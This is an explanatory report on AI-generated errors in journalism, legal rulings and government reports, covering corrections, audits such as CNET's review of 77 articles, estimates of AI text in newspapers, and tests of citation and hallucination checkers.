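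The Saturday Paper had also published an article by Tarnawsky, and its publisher bans AI in its journalism too. The paper left the article online and added a note about her "limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus". Crikey removed four articles, although nobody had pointed out a mistake in them.

The Sydney Morning Herald had a better reason to act. Cath Ellis, the pro vice-chancellor for quality and integrity at Western Sydney University, had written an article urging students not to "outsource your thinking". The university told Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional association for computing, that she had uploaded 40,000 words of her own material to Microsoft's Copilot and based her early drafts on its output, which the university called appropriate. Ellis said she had written the article with AI, which was very different from AI having written it, and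 that she wouldn't have submitted it if she had known the publisher's rules.

The Herald removed Ellis's article but also ran a news story about how she had used AI. Readers deserved to know this because her article advised people to do their own thinking. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1512* (2026) notes that the story includes an image of the removed article, so readers can still compare her advice with her method.

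An outlet may reasonably punish a contributor for breaking its rules, but it should describe a broken rule differently from a falsehood. If it uses the same sentence about editorial standards for an invented interviewee and for AI help with subheadings, readers may keep believing the invention or wrongly distrust an accurate article.

### Whether corrections change what readers believe

Most experiments on corrections concern false claims in general, not AI errors. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) describes the one closest to a newsroom's choice. Its 2,862 participants saw a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State group. Some then saw CBC retract the story, some saw an outsider question it, some saw both and some saw neither.

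Among those who saw neither message, 63% still thought the claim was accurate. The outsider's message reduced this to 53%, and CBC's retraction to 19%. Trust in CBC fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale after the retraction and by 0.06 after the outsider's message alone. In standard deviations, the retraction improved accuracy by 0.91 and reduced trust by 0.12.

An editor therefore gains little by staying quiet to protect the outlet's reputation. If a critic speaks up anyway, trust falls a bit and most readers go on believing the error. The experiment may overstate the advantage of a retraction, because CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short while the outsider only asked pointed questions. It also measured beliefs immediately, and most of the American participants probably didn't know CBC well.

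Researchers disagree about whether corrections work on false scientific claims. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin, which combined 245 results from 75 studies, found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes that result, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) have replied. The disagreement matters for documents like the American report on children's health, which used false references to support scientific claims.

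Retracted claims can also keep influencing people who have read the retraction. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which people read that a waterworks closed because a company had dumped toxic chemicals. They then learn that no evidence incriminates the company, but many still blame it. One likely reason is that the retraction leaves the closure unexplained. If so, the Times did well to replace the quotation falsely attributed to Poilievre with a real one instead of just deleting it.

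A few experiments have tested falsehoods from AI systems. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. A web page, a second "expert" chatbot or Drew itself then corrected the claim. Belief in the claim fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the three groups. People who saw Drew correct itself rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with about 4.8 in the other groups.

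Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction does not damage a chatbot's credibility, but they measured trust only at the end, so they can't tell whether Drew's rating had fallen. The web page was as effective as Drew, whereas the outsider in the CBC experiment was much less effective than CBC. The web page explained the mistake, while the outsider only raised doubts, so a clear explanation may matter more to belief than who gives it.

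*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a correction far more detailed than most newspaper corrections. After a language model had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted each false claim the first had made. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

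In both studies, the researchers planned the falsehoods and corrected them in the same session. Neither study tested an invented quotation in a news article or a correction published two weeks later, which many of the original readers won't see.

Studies of deepfakes, AI-made videos of things people never said or did, test warnings given before people see the false material. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the second, participants watched a fictional official confess to taking a bribe and rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with a warning that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 in a control group that couldn't hear the confession over background noise. The warning removed a little over 60% of the video's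 influence.

Some participants relied on the video even though they believed the warning. They may have been playing along, since the official and his crime were fictional. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also found in two further experiments that a warning only partly reduced the effect. A false footnote is much less vivid than a filmed confession, but an institution that keeps a false text online shouldn't assume that a warning will make it harmless.

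### Copies and citations that outlast a correction

A correction often changes only one copy of the text. The Sun-Times could not correct its printed supplements, and web archives keep copies of online articles. After Ars Technica removed its article, Shambaugh linked his readers to an archived version, in a passage that Techdirt quotes. A page archived before a removal has no retraction notice, so anyone who reaches it directly sees the false quotations as they first appeared.

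Search tools don't always help people establish that a quotation is false. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a writer whom Peter Vandermeersch misquoted describes looking for the source of a supposed remark about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI-generated search summary pointed to someone else's speech, which quoted the writer on another subject. A less persistent searcher might have taken that as confirmation that the remark was real.

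Later documents that repeat an error are harder to correct because their writers may never hear about it. In the Outlook Therapeutics case, lawyers pointed out the errors in Neals's opinion after the shareholders had cited it. When a student or a civil servant copies a false reference from a government report, nobody has the job of pointing out the error.

Legal databases have had to deal with fabricated citations that judges repeat in order to expose them. In *Mata*, Judge Castel attached a copy of the invented *Varghese* decision to his opinion, watermarked with a warning not to cite it. UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American services, at first included the decision's full text with the opinion and turned its citations into links. Within a few days they had added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image, which researchers could still read but which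 had no working links.

Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice above rulings that discuss fabricated citations. Westlaw's notice attributes the citations to "AI tools used by a party or counsel" and not to the court. That wording would be wrong for a ruling whose errors came from the judge's own office. Lexis also adds a warning symbol and plans to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see whether the problem is an invented case, an invented case name attached to a real citation, a false quotation, or a false account of what a court decided.

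Lexis and Westlaw have both sometimes linked a fake case to the real one that shares its citation. A reader who clicks such a link reaches a genuine decision, so the fake looks real to anyone who doesn't read on. On 5 June 2026, Lexis had warnings on 889 rulings and Westlaw on 797, so at least 92 of the rulings with a warning on Lexis either had none on Westlaw or weren't on Westlaw at all.

The treatment of *Varghese* seems to have worked. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count, but only one had cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a lawyer over hallucinated cases. However, *Varghese* is the most famous fake case, and lawyers are less likely to recognise an obscure one. The count also covers only court decisions, so it leaves out briefs.

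### Deleting a false text or preserving it with a warning

The best reason to delete a false text, such as the invented passage from *Amato*, is that people may keep using it. The deepfake experiments also suggest that false material influences some readers even when they know it is false. Search results and AI summaries may reproduce the false text without the warning above it. If the text is about a private person, each new reader can add to the harm.

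But deletion usually removes only the institution's own copy. The archived copies that remain have no warning, so they are more likely to mislead readers than a copy with a warning at the top. Shambaugh, whom Ars Technica had misquoted, wanted readers to be able to see the article. If the site had kept a copy with a warning, he could have linked to that instead.

Readers also need the original version to check what an institution claims about its error. The second version of Deloitte's report cites six plausible sources in place of one mistitled article, which readers can see only by comparing it with the first.

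Vandermeersch wrote in his apology that he had wrongly put words into people's mouths when he should have presented them as paraphrases. The writer in CJR replied that there was nothing to paraphrase. Vandermeersch had quoted eight people from an issue of a journalism project in which none of them appeared. Readers who saw only his explanation would have thought he had been careless with real remarks.

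Newspapers had to decide whether to keep the original text of changed articles long before chatbots existed. Wilner (2020), who interviewed current and former library and editorial staff at The New York Times and the Los Angeles Times, asked whether the public has an interest in preserving earlier versions and how newspapers should do it. The New York Times chose to keep the text of Alex Preston's book review. Kavanagh notes that the review is still online, below an editors' note that links to the Guardian review that Preston's borrowed from, so readers can compare the two.

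Keeping the old version available with a clear warning is the better default, especially for courts and governments, whose texts affect people's rights. The Fifth Circuit could examine Judge Wingate's removed order only because the state had kept a copy. The warning should appear on every page, as Castel's watermark did, since people share single pages and screenshots. Publishing the old version as an image and asking search engines not to list it would make accidental reuse less likely, while still letting anyone check it.

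When a falsehood is too harmful to repeat, such as an invented accusation against a private individual, an institution can describe the error without reprinting it and keep the full text for a court or regulator that needs it. The Sacramento Bee could have told readers that an earlier version of its Swalwell article had misidentified, or left unclear, which woman made one of the statements. That would have corrected the record without again attributing the statement to the wrong woman.

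## How long errors stood and how many were missed

A correction helps only people who read the text afterwards, so an error's harm depends partly on how long it stood. The table gives the detection lag and the correction lag for nine cases with fairly reliable dates. An asterisk marks a lag based on an uncertain date.

| Text | Published | Detection lag | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET on compound interest | 12 January 2023 | 4 days or less* | 4 days |
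| Business Insider, two Margaux Blanchard essays | April 2025 | About 4 months* | About 4 months* |
| Ars Technica on Scott Shambaugh | 13 February 2026 | Same day* | Same day* |
| New York Times on Pierre Poilievre | 14 April 2026 | 1 day | 17 days |
| Brief in *Mata v. Avianca* | 1 March 2023 | 14 days | Never withdrawn |
| Judge Neals's CorMedix opinion | 30 June 2025 | Under 22 days* | 23 days |
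| Judge Wingate's restraining order | 20 July 2025 | 2 days | 3 days, in part |
| Deloitte's Newfoundland health plan | May 2025 | About 6 months* | Over 6 months* |
| Deloitte's Australian welfare review | 14 August 2025 | 8 days or less* | 50 days |

The time between a report of an error and its correction depends a lot on who hears about the error. Business Insider removed its two essays within hours of a journalist's questions, while the Times took 16 days to act after a reader asked about its quotation on social media. The Australian correction took about six weeks, but that delay is easier to excuse because Deloitte had to check and rewrite a long report.

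Some of the correction lags also understate how long errors stood, because the first correction didn't fix every error. Wingate's replacement order still cited a nonexistent case 15 months later. The Australian department replaced Deloitte's report a second time 173 days after first publishing it.

The median detection lag in the table is eight days. The mean is more than five weeks, because Business Insider and Newfoundland account for about 300 of the roughly 350 total days. Neither figure is a reliable guide to a typical error, because all nine cases became news and most involved institutions that many people watch closely. A wrong statistic in a county newspaper may have a few hundred readers, none of whom has any reason to check it.

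The figures for recent years also leave out slow discoveries. If an error from April 2026 takes a year to find, it cannot appear in a table made in December 2026, so recent errors look quicker to catch than they are. An error that nobody ever notices has no detection lag to record, however long it stands.

### CNET's review of 77 articles

An audit, a systematic check of a whole body of published work, can find errors that nobody has complained about. The technology site CNET did an early audit in January 2023. According to Thorbecke's *Plagued with errors*, CNET had been using an "internally designed AI engine" since November 2022 to help write basic explainers about financial services. Editors produced the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts. The trial covered 77 articles, about 1% of what CNET published in that period.

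CNET published the articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff". According to The Desk's *CNET rolls back AI-created articles over errors*, readers had to hover over the byline to learn that AI was involved. Futurism revealed the trial in January. Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief, responded that an editor with expertise in the subject had reviewed and fact-checked every article.

Futurism then read "What Is Compound Interest?", one of the articles Guglielmo had highlighted in her response. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) sets out three mistakes in it. One was the claim that someone who deposits $10,000 at 3% interest, compounded annually, will earn $10,300 in the first year. The correct new balance is $10,300, but the saver earns only $300. The mistake is easy to miss when skimming because the number looks familiar.

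The second mistake could have cost a borrower more. According to the article, a $25,000 car loan at 4% costs a flat $1,000 a year in interest. Borrowers normally pay interest only on what they still owe, so the charge falls with each payment. On a five-year loan repaid monthly, the total interest would be about $2,600, not the $5,000 the article implied. The article also claimed one-year certificates of deposit, or fixed-term savings accounts, compound only once. Futurism quickly found one from Chase that compounds daily and one from Capital One that compounds monthly.

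Michael Dowling, a finance professor in Dublin, confirmed the first two errors. Neither took much expertise to find, though CNET's editor had supposedly just checked the article. Readers who understood compound interest could have spotted the first error, but they had little reason to read a beginner's guide.

CNET corrected the article after Futurism contacted it. InsideHook's *CNET’s AI-Assisted Articles Are Making Big Mistakes* gives 12 January as the publication date, and Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction* reproduces part of the correction, dated 16 January. CNET's staff had meanwhile found another error themselves, a confusion between a savings account's annual percentage rate and its annual percentage yield, which includes compounding. CNET also added a note to almost all of its other AI-assisted articles, telling readers it was checking them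 for accuracy.

That review led to corrections on 41 of the 77 articles (53%). Futurism had identified errors in one of them. If any of the November articles were among the 41, their errors had stood for about two months without a known complaint.

CNET corrected 53% of its AI-written articles, but many of the corrections were minor, such as fixes to incomplete company names and to wording that senior editors found vague. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that CNET also replaced phrases in some articles that "were not entirely original", though these may have been accurate. CNET said that either the editor had not used its plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the copied text. Guglielmo never said how many articles made up the "small number" that needed substantial correction.

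The true number of faulty articles could also be higher than 41, because the company whose editors had approved the articles did the review itself. An editor who missed a mistake in November could miss it again in January. The count does not separate the software's mistakes from any that editors added when they expanded the drafts.

### Other audits that followed an exposure

Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, audited the newsletter of Peter Vandermeersch, the Mediahuis fellow who had admitted leaving false quotations uncorrected. Van den Bos had become suspicious of a post about a journalism project at Columbia University. CJR reports that he found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts, or 28%.

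NRC, the newspaper that published the investigation, reported that some quotations did not appear in the articles and scientific studies Vandermeersch had cited for them. Those quotations could still have been real but attributed to the wrong source. However, Desmarais adds that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements. One was Emily Bell, a Columbia professor, to whom Vandermeersch had attributed a remark that journalism's next frontier was "immersive understanding". According to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026), she told NRC she hoped she hadn't said it, "because it makes me sound like an idiot".

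Checking quotations against their sources works only when the writer names a source. It can't test a remark from a private conversation, and it wouldn't find a wrong date or statistic. So the share of posts with some kind of error may well have been higher than 28%.

The lag is hard to measure because Vandermeersch knew about part of the problem before the public did. The 53 posts began in October 2025, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026), and NRC's investigation appeared in March 2026, so the oldest false quotations could have stood for about five months. But Desmarais reports that Vandermeersch first learned in 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations. If he had checked the rest then, he might have found most of the 15 himself. Two newspapers in the group, the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph,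 had republished some of his posts and later had to take them down.

After publishing two essays by the fictitious Margaux Blanchard, Business Insider removed 38 others in early September 2025, according to a Washington Post report quoted on Slashdot. Jamie Heller, the editor-in-chief, told staff that the first case had led to a fuller investigation of suspicious articles under various names. The Post also linked the supposed author of one of the 38 to someone using the Blanchard name.

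The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* reports that Business Insider removed at least 34 articles under 13 names, while Techdirt's *Business Insider Pulls 40+ Essays After Getting Conned By AI-Using Scammers* (2025) puts the total at "upward of 40". The 38 and the two Blanchard essays make 40, so the higher figure is probably about right. Both figures count essays whose contributors Business Insider doubted. The Daily Beast reports only a suspicion that AI helped to write them, and a real person using a false name could have told a true story.

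None of these results measures the error rate of AI-assisted journalism as a whole. CNET's 53% covers one tool from the winter of 2022–23, before most newsrooms had any experience with such software. The 28% covers one man's newsletter from a period when he was enthusiastically using chatbots to summarise reports. Business Insider's number is a count, which can't be converted to a rate without the number of essays the outlet examined.

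All three audits also began because somebody had already found a problem, so they covered work where errors were likely. Even then the results vary widely. Ars Technica reported that its review of recent work found no further problems, and the consultant Berlingske hired found only small mistakes unrelated to AI. Estimating a general error rate would require checking articles chosen at random.

### How much news is written with AI

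The best evidence from a broad sample comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. About twice a week, they downloaded up to 50 new articles from each paper's RSS feed, an automatic list of a site's latest articles. The AI-text detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of the collected articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others looked AI-generated.

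Together that is about 9%, but the use of AI was uneven. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller papers. It flagged 8% of the English articles and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. To test whether machine translation could explain the difference between languages, Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran the detector again. On average, the translations looked less like AI than the originals. But the test used only one translation model, and some papers may translate their articles differently.

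The sample is large but not random. Russell and colleagues started with 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the quarter or so that they could reach and that had a working feed. Print-only papers are missing.

The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found only seven that disclosed the use of AI. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers. Readers therefore usually can't learn from the newspaper which articles deserve an extra check.

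An estimate like this depends on how often the detector is wrong. Pangram's maker reports that it wrongly flags about one human-written news article in 100,000, while an outside study cited by Russell and colleagues found 0.08%. The researchers also tested it on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, the highest of these rates, only about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false alarms. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, so the test on old articles is more persuasive than the company's figure.

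But of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, another detector, GPTZero, classified 108 as human. The researchers attributed this mainly to how the two programs treat texts that mix human and AI writing. If they are right, whether an article counts as AI-written or AI-edited depends partly on the choice of software.

Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them with a standard formula:

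$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{share of AI texts caught} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer version of Pangram caught 96.7% of AI texts and wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. With that detection rate, a flagged share of 9.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 9.0 / 96.6, or about 9.3%, which is only slightly higher than the uncorrected share.

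False flags matter much more when AI use is rare. Russell and colleagues also studied opinion articles in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, and report that the share flagged for AI use rose about 25-fold, from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. The share did rise, but the 25-fold figure is unreliable because Pangram also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the older articles, so the true share in 2022 could have been zero.

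### How many of those articles contain errors

Russell and colleagues also fact-checked 200 articles by hand, 100 that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled as human. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and in five of those labelled human. Typical examples were invented quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates for events.

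If the 41% holds for all the articles labelled as AI-generated, about 4,000 articles in the collection contained such a claim. Because the sample was 100 articles, sampling error alone gives a range of about 3,100 to 5,000. The estimate covers three months at about 1,500 papers and leaves out the mixed articles. Tobitt's round-up of AI mistakes in journalism covers several years and several countries but has far fewer entries. Even if nine in ten of the claims were trivial, the public would know about only a small part of the rest.

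Some of the difference between the two groups may not be due to AI. Small papers use AI more and have fewer editors, so they might miss more mistakes in any article. The hallucinated claims in the five human-labelled articles could be ordinary reporting errors, or come from AI text that Pangram missed. Because Pangram labelled more than 90% of the collection as human, a 5% rate would imply about 8,500 human-labelled articles with hallucinated claims, twice as many as in the AI-generated group. That estimate is based on only five articles, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

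These figures are also more than a year old. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. They sampled more than five million pages and used a statistical model that applies the same kind of correction as the formula above. The model allows error rates to vary with language, text length and type of site. Its false-positive rates come largely from pages collected before 2022, which should contain almost no AI text.

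That 24% covers shops, personal sites and small businesses, so it isn't an estimate for news. But the pattern resembles the one in newspapers. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred most heavily linked domains and 27.5% on the least connected ones. AI text was also less common on government sites than on commercial ones. The closest figure to newer newspaper data comes from a test of detectors that Desai and colleagues ran on 1,000 recent news articles, in which Pangram labelled 188 as containing AI writing. They ran the test to see whether different detectors agreed, not to measure how common AI is in the press.

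Outsiders have also begun to use AI detectors on the press. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* that Pangram has been credited with exposing AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Russell and colleagues found the least AI in news articles at papers of this kind. Exposing a famous paper attracts more attention than exposing a small one, so the known cases will probably include even more from national papers. The small papers that use AI most may keep making errors that nobody looks for.

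### Estimating missing cases from two lists

Researchers can estimate how many cases their records miss by comparing two independent lists. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose, purely as an example, that one list contains 60 published AI errors and another contains 40, and that 20 appear on both. The second list has caught 20 of the first list's 60 cases, or one in three. If it catches one in three of all cases, its 40 entries imply a total of 120:

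$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{60 \times 40}{20} = 120$$

The two lists have 60 and 40 cases and share 20, so together they contain 80 different cases. An estimated 40 more cases are on neither list.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. Copying breaks that assumption. Suppose the keeper of the second list adds ten cases copied from the first. The second list now has 50 entries and shares 30 with the first, so the estimated total falls to 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. The two lists still contain the same 80 cases between them, but the estimate of missing cases has halved from 40 to 20. If the keeper copies the whole first list, the estimate of missing cases falls to zero.

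Two lists can overlap too much even if neither keeper looks at the other's work. Both may read the same news sites, and both will hear about a scandal at The New York Times. Readers who send cases to Tobitt will mostly know about cases already in the news. This extra overlap makes the estimated total too low.

Other differences make the estimate of missed cases too high, because the formula produces a higher estimate when the lists share fewer cases. A list that covers mainly Britain will share few cases with one that covers mainly the United States. The overlap also shrinks if one keeper accepts suspected cases and the other requires confirmation, as the British and international lists of court cases do. Before comparing lists, a researcher would have to apply the same definition, country and period to both, then check by hand which entries describe the same event.

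Even a careful comparison of the lists can estimate only how many errors somebody has discovered. An invented quotation that no reader has questioned cannot appear on either list, so it isn't among the 40 missing cases in the example. Counting such errors requires checking a random sample of published texts line by line.

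## Checks added to prevent further errors

Checking every line of a text is slow, so some institutions now start with software such as citation checkers, which look up the cited sources and flag any they can't find or match. Courts and lawmakers have also written rules. Some require people to verify AI output, while others only require them to disclose it. Identity checks on contributors and fines for lawyers may make errors less likely, but they don't show whether a particular sentence is true.

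### How a citation checker works

In a full check, the software extracts each reference from the document, searches for the source, compares the details, looks for any quoted words in the source, and judges whether the source supports the claim. The table matches each step with an error it could have caught.

| Step | What it can catch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the reference | Nothing by itself | None |
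| Search for the source | A source that does not exist | *Varghese*, in *Mata v. Avianca* |
| Match the details | A real source with a wrong author, title or date | Terry Carney's article, in Deloitte's Australian review |
| Compare quotations | A false quotation from a real source | The eight real cases that Steven Feldman misquoted |
| Judge support | A real source that does not support the claim | The three decisions misreported in the CorMedix opinion |

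A mistake in the first step of a check causes errors in the later ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an author called Chesñevar, whose name became "Ches nevar" in a publisher's records. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes six fabricated citations that a checker approved, all with titles almost identical to those of real papers. In four of the six, the software had failed to extract the authors' names or matched them poorly, so the result depended largely on the title.

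The search works best with a unique identifier, such as the volume and page number of a court case or the DOI, a permanent code that publishers give to articles. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) describes a checker that follows such identifiers first, then searches databases of papers or books, and searches the general web only if those fail. A failed search is weak evidence of fabrication because every database has gaps. In a test reported in *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a model with access to three databases tended to flag a reference as soon as one of them had no record of it, and it wrongly flagged 48% of the real references.

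Matching the details matters because many fabricated citations are partly real. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 hallucinated references in computing-education papers, and 17 of them combined a real title with at least some invented authors. A search for the title alone would have missed all 17. But requiring a perfect match will also flag genuine references, since a paper can appear online one year and in print the next.

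Software can check quotations reliably if it has the full text of the source. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested models on 1,300 legal passages, many of them from real briefs to which the researchers had added errors. They made each misquotation by replacing one or two words with synonyms. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, caught 95.2% of the misquotations but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because page numbers weren't always freely available. A newspaper could check quotations from a speech or a blog post the same way, but for an interview it would need a recording or transcript.

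Asking a chatbot whether a source exists, as Steven Schwartz did in *Mata*, does not replace these steps. Tong and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, 467 faulty academic citations mixed with 2,889 sound ones. Without any lookup, the model caught 120 of the faulty ones. Inside their checker, it caught 378 and raised the same number of false alarms as before. Even a model that can search may judge badly without instructions on how to weigh the results. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 13 older models with web search averaged 38% accuracy on 100 references, half of them invalid, where random guessing would average 50%.

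### Judging whether a source supports a claim

The last step, checking whether the cited text supports the claim, is the hardest to automate. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) took real citations from court opinions and briefs and changed either the case or only the page number. It then gave 14 model configurations the paragraph and the cited text and asked whether the text supported the paragraph. The models caught 93–100% of the swaps to an unrelated case, but 37–61% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

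Verma found that the models often accepted a page because it was on the right topic. For example, a brief might cite a case for the rule that officials must give notice before taking someone's property, but the cited page discusses what compensation the owner can get. A model might accept the page because it covers the same dispute in much of the same vocabulary, and a hurried lawyer might too.

The models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but also flagged 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages and flagged only 4% of the valid citations. Today's strongest models may do better, though in Verma's test GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than the older GPT-5.

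*GANDR* (2026) shows that an AI checking tool's exact verdicts deserve little weight. Two people with legal training labeled 148 claims from AI-generated legal answers as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. The tool's label matched theirs only 45.8% of the time. Often the tool and the reviewers both labeled the support inadequate but disagreed about the type of failure, so the tool may still be useful for choosing which claims a person should read first.

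Companies already sell legal checkers that they say cover this step. ABA Journal describes one, BriefCatch RealityCheck, which combines database lookups with AI analysis to find misquoted language and misdescribed rulings. Verma tested general-purpose models, so his error rates may not apply to such products. A firm considering one should ask for its results on real cases cited with wrong page references, since almost any checker will flag a case that doesn't exist.

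### Why most alarms can be false

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) independently tested how often five free academic checkers flag genuine references. They ran the checkers on 104 references from three documents, after checking each reference by hand and finding problems with 33.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
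|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |

The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document. But every checker flagged more than a quarter of the correct references, and the one with the fewest false alarms missed 15 of the 33 problems.

Even a far better checker produces mostly false alarms when fabricated citations are rare. Take a hypothetical collection of 1,000 references, of which 10 are fake. The checker catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real references. On average it raises 9.5 true alarms and, from the 990 real references, 19.8 false ones:

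$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 19.8} \approx 32\%$$

About one in three of the checker's flags is correct. Catching every fake would raise that share only to 34%, while cutting false alarms to 1% of real references would raise it to 49%. Reducing false alarms helps much more because there are 99 real references for every fake one.

The same arithmetic can make a checker look better in a test than in an office. In Tong and colleagues' test of 3,356 citations, 14% of the citations were faulty, and 88% of their checker's flags were right. If only 1% had been faulty, the same error rates would have made about 30% of the flags right. Kim and colleagues make a similar calculation for 13 verification tools, most of them language models without search. The tools wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of real references. If 2% of references were fake, the best tools would find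 one fake in every six to ten flags, and the worst would find fewer than one in 35.

Recent sources are harder for models to check. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real papers in the main test by Kim and colleagues, which mostly date from 2021–2023, and 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. Many models treat papers published after their training data ends as suspicious because those papers aren't in the data. This could matter a lot for newspapers and government departments, which often cite sources published only a month earlier.

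Kim and colleagues got their best results by using a rule-based checker for the clear cases and a language model only for the uncertain ones. Two versions of this method caught 99% of fake references and wrongly flagged about 4% of real ones. Because they had developed the rule-based checker alongside the test, they treat these figures as an upper bound.

False alarms matter more when someone has more references to check. With a 2% false-alarm rate, a lawyer whose brief cites 40 cases will get about one false alarm and can deal with it in a few minutes. ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, received 19,525 submissions. If each cited 40 works, the same checker would wrongly flag more than 15,000 references.

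### What screenings of research papers found

Anyone who publishes reports with footnotes can learn from research conferences, which have tried citation checkers on a large scale. ICLR's checker searched several databases and the web, but it had what the organisers called a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real works whose titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each paper with a flagged reference. ICLR rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations without completing their review, and let authors appeal.

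Reviewers for the 2026 computational linguistics conference ACL found nonexistent references in some submissions. A final automated check, confirmed by human experts, then found them in more than 100 papers that ACL had already accepted. ACL rejected those papers, although some authors may already have booked travel. An earlier check would have caught the same references with less disruption.

Older papers from the same field suggest how quickly the problem grew. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers 17,842 papers from three conferences in 2024 and 2025 and, after manual checks, identifies about 300 with hallucinated references. According to Denny and colleagues, 20 of those were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of papers affected rose from about 0.3% to 2.6%.

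Two screenings of papers from the AI conference NeurIPS found very different error rates. Kim and colleagues report that GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025, or about 1%. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one NeurIPS paper in 20. It counted references with badly wrong author lists as well as works that don't exist, which probably explains part of the gap. The study also used RefChecker, which wrongly flagged half of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test. The study's own false-alarm rate should be lower because it excludes minor errors such as a wrong year, but some of its likely hallucinations may still be honest mistakes.

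Denny and colleagues show how much manual checking can shrink a list of suspicious references. They used software and an initial manual review to pick out 464 suspicious references from 113,588 in computing-education papers. Repeated manual searches confirmed 30 of these as hallucinated, or about one in 15. Errors in the publisher's database often caused false suspicion. In an earlier stage, they examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records, and in 229 of them the printed paper was correct and the database was wrong.

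Wrongly flagging a reference can do serious harm if nobody checks the flag. According to GPTZero, the 2026 policy of EMNLP, another language-technology conference, allows a paper to be rejected and its authors barred from submitting for two years over a single unverifiable reference. "Unverifiable" covers more than "nonexistent", so a genuine report that a small charity has since removed from its website might fail the standard.

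### What AI-text detectors can and cannot find

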